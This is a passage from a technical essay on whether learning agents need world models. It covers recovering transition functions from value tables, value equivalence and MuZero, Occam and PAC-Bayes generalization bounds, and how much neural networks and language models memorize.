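Solving for |S| unknowns takes |S| linearly independent equations, so |S| − 1 reward functions are enough if their equations are independent. One can check this by writing each value function as a list of |S| numbers, adding a list of ones to the set, and confirming that no list is a weighted sum of the others. The same lists appear in the equations for every state and action, so one check covers the whole environment.

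The lamp machine has two states, so a single reward function is enough, provided the two states have different values, which here are 10 and 8.63. The entry for pressing the button with the lamp off gives 10p + 8.63(1 − p) = 8.63 / 0.9, so p = 0.7. For the courier's original payments, by contrast, the equation for the lift is 10p + 10(1 − p) = 10, which holds for every p. The lamp machine's table of values thus encodes the button's reliability, although the policy it produces, "always press", does not. Richens and colleagues worked only from actions, which is why they needed either-or goals.

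In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) prove that in any finite environment, almost every choice of |S| − 1 reward functions determines the transition function, meaning that reward functions drawn at random from a continuous range would fail with probability zero. (Their rewards depend on the state the agent reaches, so r + γV replaces V in the equations.) They also construct an exception with three states and a goal for each, in which the equations become redundant only when γ is exactly 1/√2.

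Fewer reward functions are enough if each action has few possible results. If an action can lead to at most N states, Letcher and colleagues need N − 1 reward functions when they know which states those are, and 2N − 1 when they don't.

When every action has a single certain result, one value table can be enough to recover the transitions. Adamczyk calculates what the next state must be worth and looks for the state with that value. This identifies every transition if all states have different values. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, it still works if the errors in the values are less than about a quarter of the smallest gap between any two states' values. The method can't distinguish states with equal values, such as squares equally far from the exit in a maze where the agent is rewarded only for reaching the exit. A table for another task can narrow the candidates, because it will usually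 have different ties and the true next state must be among the candidates in both tables.

When results are random, more information about the same reward cannot replace information about new rewards. Suppose an action leads to one of three rooms, where the agent stays forever and collects 0, 1 or 2 points per step. The rooms' probabilities are 1/3 each in one version of the environment and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 in another. The average is one point per step in both, so every policy has the same value in both versions, whatever the discount factor. Letcher and colleagues prove that environments with four or more states can have this problem whatever the reward function is.

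They also developed P-learning, a method for recovering the model. Q-learning adjusts values until they fit the environment, while P-learning keeps an agent's values fixed and adjusts a candidate transition function until it fits them. In a small grid world of four rooms, one goal was enough to recover a nearly perfect model when movement was certain. It took four goals when wind could push the agent aside, and twenty when the agent could be teleported anywhere.

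They also trained an agent to move the tip of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, to any of four positions. The agent's value estimates were only roughly right, but the model recovered from them was very accurate. Planning with that model gave nearly optimal behaviour on new goals, including reaching a given joint velocity, although the training goals had concerned only position. Across networks of different sizes, agents that performed better tended to have more accurate recovered models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between performance and model error.

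The original agent had no values for the velocity goals, so an outside planner had to use the model to pursue them. It is also unclear how much of the model's accuracy comes from the agent. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on positions and another on velocities in MountainCar, where a car has to rock its way out of a valley. The two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth, which the researchers take as a sign that agents with different objectives can encode similar models. But the models also share most of their errors, and those errors might come from the extraction method.

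The linear equations show that value tables lose their storage advantage as tasks are added. With 20 states and 5 actions, 19 value tables have 1,900 entries, which is also the number of free transition probabilities. By the time the tables are guaranteed to determine the transition function, they take up as much space as it does. Each further task adds 100 entries, whereas an agent that plans with a transition function needs only the new reward. Even for one task, the table may not be the shorter description, because transition probabilities that follow a simple pattern take up little space. Letcher and colleagues cite a proof that in some environments the transition function has an exponentially smaller circuit than the optimal values.

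Q-learning is therefore a counterexample to the claim that capable agents need world models if "capable" means optimal at one fixed task. An agent with accurate values for many different rewards is not a counterexample, because those values encode a model even if the agent learned all of them model-free. Such an agent can still lack an explicit model, but it then has to learn each new task from experience.

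### Models that only have to get the values right

If one task leaves the transition function undetermined, an agent that does plan with a model may not need an accurate one either. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise. They start from the calculation that planning uses over and over. Given a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, the *Bellman update* of v at state s is the average of

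r(s, a) + γ v(s′)

over the actions a that π might take and the states s′ that might follow. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose a function assigns 10 to the red and blue offices and 6 to the green one. For a policy of taking the lift, correct models of Northgate and Southgate both give an update of 9, so they are value equivalent for that policy and function. If a second function assigns 10 to red and 2 to blue, the updates are 8.28 for Northgate and 3.24 for Southgate, and the Southgate model no longer qualifies as a model of Northgate. The choice of policies matters too. If the only policy is to take the stairs, a model can give the lift any odds and still qualify.

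Adding policies or functions can only remove models from the admissible set, and Grimm and colleagues calculate how fast it shrinks. With m independent policies and k independent functions, the number of probabilities that can still vary freely is at most

|S| (|S||A| − mk).

In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, five policies can cover every action in every state. Ten functions then leave at most 1,000 free probabilities, and twenty leave none, so only the true transition function remains. One of the twenty can be a constant function, whose updates are correct in any model that has the right rewards. The other nineteen determine the transition probabilities, as the nineteen reward functions do in the linear equations. A function that is a weighted sum of the others does not reduce the number of free probabilities.

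An agent with limited capacity may not be able to represent the true transition function, and then none of the models it can represent would pass every test. Grimm and colleagues argue that such an agent should use its capacity for the policies and functions it will actually plan with. The courier, for example, could treat the red and blue offices as one place. Grimm and colleagues also prove that the usual method, choosing the model that makes the observed transitions most likely, can miss a value-equivalent model the agent can represent.

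Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) later weakened this requirement in *Proper Value Equivalence*, so that a model need only give each policy its correct value function. Even when every possible policy is included, many models usually meet this requirement, and any policy that is optimal in one of them is also optimal in the real environment. With the original payments, the red and blue offices have the same value under every policy. The Southgate model is therefore good enough for planning in Northgate, and ruling it out would take a new reward, since adding policies can't do it.

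### What MuZero's model predicts

The best-known agent with a model of this kind is DeepMind's MuZero. It matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi, and set records on Atari video games. MuZero has to learn a substitute for the real rules of the game, which AlphaZero uses to plan.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes MuZero's three learned functions. The first turns an observation, such as a board or a screen, into a *latent state*, a list of numbers with no preset meaning. The second takes a latent state and an action and predicts the reward and the next latent state. The third takes a latent state and predicts its value and the probability of each action there. To choose a move, MuZero uses the second function to try out sequences of actions in a search tree, and the third function's predictions guide the search.

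MuZero trains on stretches of recorded play. It encodes the first observation of a stretch, then runs the model forward for a few steps, usually five or ten, using the actions the agent actually took. At each step, training penalizes errors in the predicted reward, the predicted value, and the prediction of which actions the search favored. Training does not require the latent state to match the next observation. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) describes MuZero as learning its latent dynamics implicitly, through these other predictions. Grimm and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, reducing this training error also limits how far the model can be from proper value equivalence.

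MuZero has an explicit model, but that model need not contain an accurate transition function. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) looked for one in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* by adding a decoder that turns latent states back into boards or screens. In small-board Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the decoded positions followed the real game well even over long sequences, with some mistakes. In three Atari games, the decoded screens were reliable for only about five steps, the length used in training, and small moving objects such as balls and ghosts tended to blur or vanish. The researchers trained the decoder and the agent together, which encouraged the latent states to keep what the decoder needed, so an ordinary MuZero may keep less. The decoder made little overall difference to how well the agents played.

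*λ-models* (2023) proves that when transitions are random, learning the model and the values together, as MuZero does, gives a biased result, even if the true environment is among the models the agent could learn. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) likewise proves that the usual training objective does not always recover the correct model and values, and proposes corrections. It also finds that a model that predicts a single next state can be enough for accurate values, but that learning the randomness still helps.

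Even when transitions are deterministic, MuZero's model is not fully value equivalent. Jinke He and colleagues trained 80 agents on three deterministic tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the real environment gave. Predictions one or two steps ahead were very accurate, but the errors grew with the length of the sequence, even when the agent followed its usual policy, and as the actions became less likely under that policy. In the pole and landing tasks, a model from early in training was poor at evaluating the better policies the same agent learned later, so the agent could hardly have found those policies by planning with that model.

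Jinke He and colleagues then tested how well the model supports planning without guidance. MuZero's search normally favours actions to which its learned policy gives a high probability. When they removed this preference, the search worked to some extent in the pole-balancing task but failed completely in the other two. The same search succeeded with the real rules, so the learned model was responsible for the failures. They conclude that the preference not only saves time but also keeps the search close to familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate. They suspect that much of MuZero's success comes from the way learning the model helps it represent values and policies, and less from using the model to find new ones.

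## Why a table fails on cases it has not stored

The builder of an endgame tablebase works through every position, and Watkins and Dayan's theorem about Q-learning assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Most learners see only a sample of cases in training and then have to deal with others. A bare table stores the cases from training and has no rule for the rest, so any answer it gives for them is a guess.

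### How quickly a table fills up

Suppose there are N equally likely inputs and a learner sees m of them, drawn at random with repeats allowed. Each draw misses a given input with probability 1 − 1/N, so all m draws miss it with probability

(1 − 1/N)^m ≈ e^(−m/N).

This is also the share of new cases that the table lacks, which is 37 percent when m = N and 0.7 percent when m = 5N.

Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 possible input pairs, so about 64,000 random questions would fill in nearly the whole table. A full table has no unseen cases, so the objection that tables fail on them applies only when the possible inputs greatly outnumber the examples. Nanda and colleagues' training set, for instance, held 3,831 different pairs. A table of those pairs lacks the other 70 percent, and a random guess at a missing sum has a 1 in 113 chance of being right.

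When many inputs are rare, a table needs a very large number of samples to cover nearly all new cases. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considers inputs that follow Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common input has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 inputs and 50,000 samples, about 17 percent of the samples are inputs that appear only once. A bare table also misses about 17 percent of new cases, because a new case is one more sample, and the table lacks it if it differs from all the others. If all inputs were equally common, the table would miss 37 percent. It misses fewer under Zipf's law because a few common inputs make up much of the total. But after 250,000 samples the table still misses 5.6 percent, and it needs about 950,000 to reduce that to 0.7 percent.

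### A guarantee for short rules

A program that adds two numbers and subtracts 113 when necessary can compute the answer for every pair. But a learner can't tell that a rule is right just because it fits the examples, since a table of those examples fits them too. The *Occam bound* shows when a perfect fit is good evidence that a rule will work on new cases.

A rule that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε. It gets all m independent examples right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). For a single rule, this probability quickly becomes tiny as m grows. But a learner chooses among a huge number of rules, so one of the bad ones might fit all m examples by luck.

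To allow for this, one fixes a language in which every rule has a codeword, and lets a rule of L bits have a probability of δ × 2^(−L) of fitting by luck. If the codewords obey the Kraft–McMillan inequality, these allowances add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−εm) equal to the allowance and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all m examples has an error of at most

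(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

Suppose a program for addition modulo 113 takes 500 bits and fits all 3,831 training pairs. With δ = 0.01, the bound guarantees that its error is at most 0.09, so it answers at least 90 percent of the questions correctly. The derivation assumes independent draws, but drawing without repeats only makes it harder for a bad rule to fit the training pairs. The bound is loose, since the program's true error is zero.

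The same formula guarantees nothing for the table. Even if the table stores only the sums, in an agreed order, each sum takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8, bits unless the language favours some ways of filling in the rows over others. The bound on the error is then at least ln 113, or about 4.7, but no error can exceed 1. Collecting more pairs doesn't help as long as each new pair adds a row. A rule must take fewer than about 1.44 bits per example for the formula to guarantee anything.

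Once the table is complete, further examples add no rows and the bound begins to fall. It reaches 0.09 after 50N examples, or about 640,000, whereas the short program reached 0.09 after 3,831. The bound depends on the number of bits per example, so it is high for an incomplete table because the table uses too many bits per example, not because it is a table.

The examples must also come from the same distribution as the new cases. Suppose every training pair had a sum below 113. The rule "add the two numbers" would fit them all and be even shorter than the correct program, but it would give the wrong answer for the 49.6 percent of pairs with sums of 113 or more.

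### Why the language must come first

Someone who had seen the training pairs could design a language in which the one-bit codeword "0" stands for the table of those pairs. The formula would then give an error of at most 0.14 percent, even though the table gets 99 percent of the unseen pairs wrong. The derivation fails here because it requires each rule's allowance to be independent of the examples.

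So whether a rule is short depends on the language used to encode it. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) raises this objection to explanations that appeal to the simplicity of a trained network. Counting parameters doesn't solve the problem, because even a rule with one parameter can store a whole table. In the rule "yes if sin(αx) is positive", the digits of α can encode any list of yes/no answers for suitably chosen inputs.

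Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects an individual rule's simplicity to good generalization. The theorems give stronger guarantees when the set of candidate rules is small, whatever those rules are like. The Occam bound works the same way, since shortness helps only because few rules can be short in any one language.

A guarantee can therefore apply to a table too. Suppose someone writes down a million complete tables before anyone draws the training pairs. Picking one from the list takes 20 bits, so if one of them fits all 3,831 pairs, that table's error is at most 0.5 percent.

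### From short programs to neural networks

Writing down all of a large network's parameters exactly would usually take far more than 1.44 bits per training example. The *PAC-Bayes* bound gets around this by covering a whole range of parameter settings at once. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) It uses these quantities:

- P, the *prior*, is a probability distribution over rules, fixed before anyone sees the data.
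- Q is another distribution over rules, which may depend on the data. To answer a question, one draws a rule at random from Q.
- ê is the average error of rules drawn from Q on the m training examples, and e is their average error on new cases.
- KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q/P) over rules drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals P, and large if Q favours rules that P considered unlikely.

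With probability at least 1 − δ, every choice of Q satisfies

kl(ê‖e) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (m − 1),

where kl is the same divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities ê and e. When the training error is almost zero, this means roughly that e is at most ê plus the right-hand side. If Q puts all its weight on one rule, and P gave that rule a probability of 2^(−L), the divergence is L ln 2, nearly the same as in the Occam bound. The prior takes the place of the language. Networks benefit because Q can be spread over many nearby settings that work about equally well, and nobody has to pay for the parameters' exact values.

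Researchers applied bounds of this type to small networks as early as 2002. According to *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first useful one for a deep network in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017). They trained networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, to tell 0–4 from 5–9. They centred the prior on each network's random starting parameters, which do not depend on the data, and then adjusted Q to minimise the bound.

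The bounds guaranteed error rates of at most 16 to 22 percent, while the measured rates were around 3 percent. In the best case, the divergence was about 7,400 bits, or 0.13 bits per image, whereas a table of yes/no answers needs one bit per image. For a network that had fitted random labels, the divergence was 5.3 bits per image, and the bound was *vacuous*, meaning it ruled out no error rate.

Later work extended the bounds to language models. Because text is never completely predictable, these bounds limit how much worse a model predicts new text than its training text. The formulas are more complicated, but they too depend mainly on the number of bits per example. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first useful bounds, for models with up to about 800 million parameters, and found better guarantees for larger models. *Unlocking Tokens as Data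 Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) objected that these bounds covered only compressed models that wrote ungrammatical text. It counted each token (a word or part of a word) as an example, instead of each document, and obtained bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

The best results before 2026 came from rounding each parameter to four bits. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) does better by recording how to repeat a model's training instead of recording its parameters. At each training step, a "student" model samples batches of text, and a "teacher" model, itself trained on real text, selects one for the student to learn from. The code is a list of these selections. Anyone with the list, the untrained student and the random seed can repeat the training and get the same trained model. Each selection takes few bits when the two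 models' predictions are nearly the same.

For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently, the code takes about one bit per parameter, or 0.05 bits per training token. A plain list of the tokens would take almost 16 bits each, given a vocabulary of about 50,000. Qiu and colleagues also found that the bits per parameter fall as models grow, so larger models have tighter guarantees.

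Repeating the same data has the opposite effect. As a model trained on the same 100 million tokens over and over, its training loss kept falling, but the code grew enough to outweigh the gain. The best guarantee came after about one pass. This would be expected if repetition leads a model to store its training text. The guarantees cover the student, not the teacher. Producing the code could take impractically long, but the theorem requires only that the code exist.

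Generalization bounds depend heavily on the prior. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that even a search for a good prompt can get a vacuous bound if the prior contains no information about which prompts are likely to work. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies language models trained further on tasks with checkable answers, and counts only the bits needed to describe how this training changed the model. This is legitimate because the earlier model existed before the new examples. But a short description of the change reveals nothing about how the earlier model works. The earlier model could contain an enormous table, and the change could amount to an instruction to consult it.

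### When storing the examples works

All of these are upper bounds. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that, in the classical theory, a learner needs a limited set of candidates to have a guarantee that holds for every possible distribution of cases. A learner without that guarantee can still succeed on the distribution it actually faces.

When data are noisy, the Occam bound can be far above a rule's actual error. Suppose a random tenth of the yes/no labels in a training set are wrong. A rule that reproduces every label must contain the information about which ones are wrong, which takes about 0.47 bits per example. The bound therefore cannot fall below about 33 percent, however large the training set. Yet the rule might be right on almost everything except the mislabelled examples. Its error on new labels, a tenth of which are also wrong, would then be close to 10 percent. Neural networks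 and several other methods do fit noisy data perfectly and still generalize well, which Sterkenburg and colleagues call "benign interpolation".

A table can also respond to an unfamiliar question by giving the stored answer to the most similar question. Statisticians proved limits on the error of this *nearest-neighbour* method in the 1960s. It works when similar questions tend to have the same answer, but in addition modulo 113 they don't. If a table contains a random 30 percent of the pairs, the nearest stored pair usually differs by one in one of the two numbers, so its sum is wrong. The method answers about 9 percent of unseen questions correctly. It also requires more than a bare table, because someone has to choose a measure of similarity that suits the task, and that measure is a rule that covers new cases.

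Feldman goes further and proves that memorizing examples is sometimes the best thing a learner can do. In the basic version of his model, inputs have no structure, and the learner often cannot work out one input's label from the labels of others. The best learner stores every example and gives all other inputs whatever label seems most likely. Any other learner's expected error exceeds the best possible by at least τ₁ times the number of once-seen examples it is expected to get wrong, where

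τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

Here n is the number of training examples, α is the frequency of an input, and E is an average over the frequencies an input might have. The ratio τ₁ is the expected frequency of an input the learner has seen exactly once.

In the Zipf example, τ₁ is about 0.47/n. If there are ten equally common labels that cannot be inferred, the best learner has an error of about 15 percent, because it has not stored 17 percent of new cases and guesses those correctly about a tenth of the time. A learner that also guesses on examples it has seen only once, instead of storing their labels, has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

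A single example doesn't show how rare its kind is. A photograph of an odd-looking bird may belong to a kind that turns up once in 50,000 pictures, in which case storing its label will probably help, or to one that will practically never appear again. The learner can't distinguish these cases, so it does best to store the label in both. Feldman extends the theorem to groups of similar inputs, where memorizing one example helps with others in its group. He and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the idea on image datasets and found that removing memorized examples from the training set made the trained network noticeably less accurate.

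The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports supporting evidence from language tasks too, but cautions that the theoretical settings may not resemble typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorized examples can also help a network handle new combinations of rare features.

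When inputs have no structure, there is no rule to find, and the best learner is a table with a default guess. The statistical argument against tables therefore applies only to tasks with some regularity. Even on those tasks, an agent may do best with a general rule and a table of exceptions.

### Whether networks favour simple functions

A regularity in the task is not enough for a learner to answer new cases correctly, because the learner also has to prefer it to all the other rules that fit the training data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using seven-bit inputs that each have a yes/no answer. There are 128 inputs and 2^128 possible functions. They trained networks on 64 of the inputs, which leaves 2^64 functions that fit perfectly, one for each way of answering the other 64.

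A learner that picks one of these functions at random is equivalent to a table whose missing rows are filled in by coin toss. On average, it gets half of the unseen questions right, whatever the task. The trained networks did much better when the correct function was simple.

Mingard and colleagues gave untrained networks 100 million random parameter settings and recorded which function each one computed. They estimated a function's complexity, K, by how well a standard compression method shortened its list of 128 answers. The probability of getting a given function fell roughly as 2^(−K). The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so the two trends nearly cancel, and an untrained network is about as likely to compute a function of one complexity as of another.

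The researchers then weakened the networks' preference for simple functions by drawing the starting parameters from a wider distribution. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average function, yet the trained networks did significantly worse on simple tasks. Even that preference was too weak to offset how greatly complex functions outnumber simple ones. This is better evidence than a correlation between simplicity and success, since the researchers changed the preference and accuracy changed with it. When the correct function was very complex, all of the learners did badly. The researchers also found that wider starting distributions lowered accuracy on handwritten digits and small photographs, though those tasks were too large for the full calculation.

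Mingard and colleagues relate the networks' preference to Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives more weight to data that short computer programs can produce. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) objects to this part of their interpretation. Every method of prediction favours functions that are short in some language, so the comparison with a universal standard adds little. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures of complexity, so their finding doesn't depend on one compression method, but it is still limited to certain networks and measures.

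It is also unclear how much of the preference comes from a network's design and how much from *gradient descent*, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. One way to separate them is to test networks whose parameters are chosen at random from all the settings that fit the training data. Earlier experiments disagreed. With at most 32 training examples, these networks did worse than ones trained by gradient descent, but with larger training sets they often did as well or better.

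Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, estimated how many of a network's parameter settings fitted the training images and how accurate those settings were on new images. They used training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, and networks whose parameters could take only two values. Gradient descent's advantage over these settings generally shrank as the training set grew. With enough data, most settings that fit may generalize, so gradient descent would need no special tendency to avoid tables. These networks had only about 76,000 to 152,000 parameters, so the result may not carry over to large models. Training methods such as weight decay can also add a preference for short programs, since *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) finds that favouring small parameters strongly favours such programs.

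When a learner does well on cases too varied to cover in training, its starting assumptions must have favoured the right answers over the many others that fitted the training data equally well. Relative to those assumptions, the right answers have a short description, but that description need not include a model of anything. Altair's rule for mazes, "stay against the left wall", includes no model, and its failure rate can still be bounded. If the rule takes 100 bits to describe and has worked in 1,000 randomly chosen mazes, the Occam bound with δ = 0.01 guarantees that it will fail in at most 7.4 percent of new mazes of the same kind.

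## How much a neural network can memorize

Training might turn a neural network into something that works like a lookup table of its training examples. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether this can happen in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and gave every photograph a random label. No rule connects the photographs to these labels, so a network can get them right only by storing them in some form.

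Some of their networks were perceptrons, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Others were small versions of AlexNet and Inception, two convolutional networks, which detect the same local patterns all over an image. The table shows the networks' accuracy in percent on the training photographs and on new ones.

| Network | Parameters | Random labels, training | Random labels, new | True labels, new |
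|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 99.3 | 10.6 | 50.5 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100 | 10.5 | 52.4 |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.8 | 9.9 | 76.1 |
| Inception | 1.65 million | 100 | 9.8 | 85.8 |

All four networks also reached 100 percent accuracy on the training photographs with true labels, so we cannot tell from perfect training accuracy whether a network has found a rule. Zhang and colleagues did not have to adjust the training settings for random labels, and training took at most a few times longer. The networks could also fit labels attached to images of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network got 95.2 percent of the random labels right.

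At the time, many researchers thought that networks were kept from memorizing by *regularization*, which means measures that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Examples are weight decay, training on altered copies of the images, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. The results above used none of these. Adding weight decay and randomly cropped images raised the small Inception network's accuracy on new photographs only from 86 to 89 percent. Regularization mattered more on ImageNet, where it raised accuracy from 60 to 78 percent, but even 60 percent is far above the 0.1 percent expected from guessing. With dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network still fitted 91 percent of the random labels. AlexNet, however, could not fit the random CIFAR-10 labels with weight decay. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularization helps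 but is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalization.

They also proved that even a simple network can store any set of labels. For n examples with d input values each, a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights is enough. It computes

c(x) = w₁ max(a·x − b₁, 0) + … + wₙ max(a·x − bₙ, 0).

The d weights in a turn each example into a single number, chosen so that no two examples share one. The examples are sorted by that number, and a threshold b is placed just below each. The first example activates only the first hidden unit, so w₁ can be set to produce its label. The second activates the first two units, so w₂ can be set to make up the difference between the first unit's contribution and the second label. Continuing in this way fits every label with one hidden unit per example, much as a lookup table has one row per example. For CIFAR-10, where the networks received 2,352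 numbers per photograph, this takes 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

### Do networks memorize real data?

A network can fit random labels only by memorizing them, but it might fit true labels by learning a rule. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) looked for signs of which happens. Storing examples in a table would make them all equally hard, whereas learning a rule would make typical examples easier than odd ones. They trained a perceptron 100 times from different starting points, for one pass through the data each time, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it classified some examples correctly almost every time and others almost never. When noise replaced the images, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce.

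Enlarging the training set also slowed training far more when the data contained noise, as one would expect if each random example needs separate storage while a real one often fits a pattern the network has already learned. When only some labels were random, accuracy on new images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as it fitted the false labels. These networks seem to learn a rule first and store the exceptions afterwards.

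Arpit and colleagues also qualified the earlier conclusion about regularization by showing that it can hinder memorization, even if networks generalize without it. Dropout, especially when combined with training the network on images designed to mislead it, could greatly reduce how well the network fitted random labels in the available time, with little loss of accuracy on real data.

Later research also found that networks trained on random labels can learn more than a lookup table. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on random labels and then on fresh images. The first stage sometimes made the second easier because the network had learned properties of the images. It could also hinder the second when later layers had become too specialized. Researchers have not agreed on where a network stores what it memorizes. According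 to *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025), some evidence points to the last layers and some to neurons scattered throughout the network.

The original result still holds as a claim about what training can do. Sterkenburg and colleagues use it to reject the suggestion that training confines large networks to a small set of simple rules, since the same training can also make them fit random labels.

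A deep network built entirely from lookup tables can even generalize. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, describes one that classified new images in a simple two-class version of a handwritten-digit task. Presumably this works because each small table receives only a few values, so a new image often leads to entries that training has already filled. According to the survey, the design is unlikely to work on harder tasks.

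### From two labels per weight to hundreds

The construction with 2n + d weights uses more than two weights per example. How few would do? Thomas Cover answered this for a single unit that multiplies d inputs by d weights, adds the results, and answers yes if the sum is positive. In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964), he counted the ways such a unit can label N points. If no d of the points are linearly dependent, the number is

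C(N, d) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1) ].

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives this by adding one point at a time. Each way of labelling the old points corresponds to a boundary between yes and no. If such a boundary can pass through the new point, a slight tilt puts the point on either side, so the old labelling leads to two new ones. Otherwise it leads to one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one weight's worth of freedom, which gives

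C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1).

A unit with two weights can fit 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 possible labellings of four points. The share it can fit is always exactly half when there are twice as many points as weights, and it falls more sharply around that ratio as the unit gets larger. A unit with 100 weights can fit a random labelling of 180 points with probability 0.93, but of 220 points with probability 0.09. Cover therefore put the unit's capacity at two patterns per weight, or two bits per weight, since each yes/no label is one bit.

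He also asked when the training points determine the answer for a new one. In a large unit below capacity, they almost never do, because some boundaries that fit the training points put the new point on one side and some put it on the other. Even with three training points per weight, about half of new points remain ambiguous if the labels are chosen at random from the labelings the unit can fit.

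Networks with several layers seem to do much better. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, showed that about √N hidden units can memorize most sets of N points, although connecting those units still takes about N weights. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, reduced the number of weights to about √N, if the points are not too close together. For 50,000 examples, that would be a few hundred weights, multiplied by a constant and a logarithmic factor.

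It seems impossible for so few numbers to hold so many labels, but their network stores a great deal in each one:

1. It converts each input to a position on a line, as in the earlier construction.
2. It divides the line into about √N stretches with about √N examples in each. For each stretch, one very long whole number contains the positions of all its examples, and another contains their labels, written one after the other in binary.
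3. Given an input, the network selects the two long numbers for its stretch. Layer by layer, it extracts one stored position after another and compares it with the input's. When they match, it outputs the corresponding label.

This construction is a lookup table even in Harwood's strict sense, since it stores the inputs too. With 50,000 examples, there would be roughly 224 stretches of 224 examples. At four bits per label, a single weight has to hold 896 bits of labels. Together, 224 such weights hold about as many bits as a plain list of the labels, 200,000, so the construction reduces the number of weights but not the number of bits.

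Vardi and colleagues prove that a network of any design must store more bits in each weight if it is to memorize the same number of points with fewer weights. A network with W weights of B bits each takes about WB bits to describe, plus some multiple of W log W for its wiring. As with programs, a description that can capture any yes/no labelling of N points needs at least N bits. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) gives a construction that also keeps the right label when an input moves slightly, and it too needs about √N bits per weight. Real networks usually store only 16 or 32 bits per weight, which rules out these constructions for large N. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether standard training could find a solution with far fewer weights than examples.

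### The CIFAR-10 labels in bits

A random choice among ten labels carries log₂ 10 bits, or about 3.32, so the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10 take about 166,000 bits to store. The smallest network that Zhang and colleagues tested has 1,209,866 parameters. At 32 bits each, the parameters can hold at most 38.7 million bits, which is 233 times as many as the labels take.

Training uses only a small part of that space. *Local Redundancy* (2026) reports that an image classifier trained on synthetic random data memorized at most 1.0 bits per parameter, and a time-series model at most 1.7. If the small perceptron could also store one bit per parameter, the labels would fill about 14 percent of its capacity, so it is unsurprising that the network could fit them.

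The network only has to tell the photographs apart and attach the right label to each. It could not store the photographs themselves, which take up 1.2 billion bits uncompressed at their original size, about 32 times as many as the perceptron's parameters do. It resembles a list that contains only outputs, with a program that calculates each output's position from the input.

### How much language models memorize

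A language model can produce a sentence from its training data because it stored the sentence or because the sentence was predictable. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two by comparing the model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of how such data arise. They define the *unintended memorization* of a text x as

H(x | reference) − H(x | reference and trained model),

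where H is the number of bits it takes to write x down with the help of the models named. In practice they calculate H from the probability that a model gives the text, and when both models are available they use the higher probability. Information that the trained model has about the general process counts as generalization.

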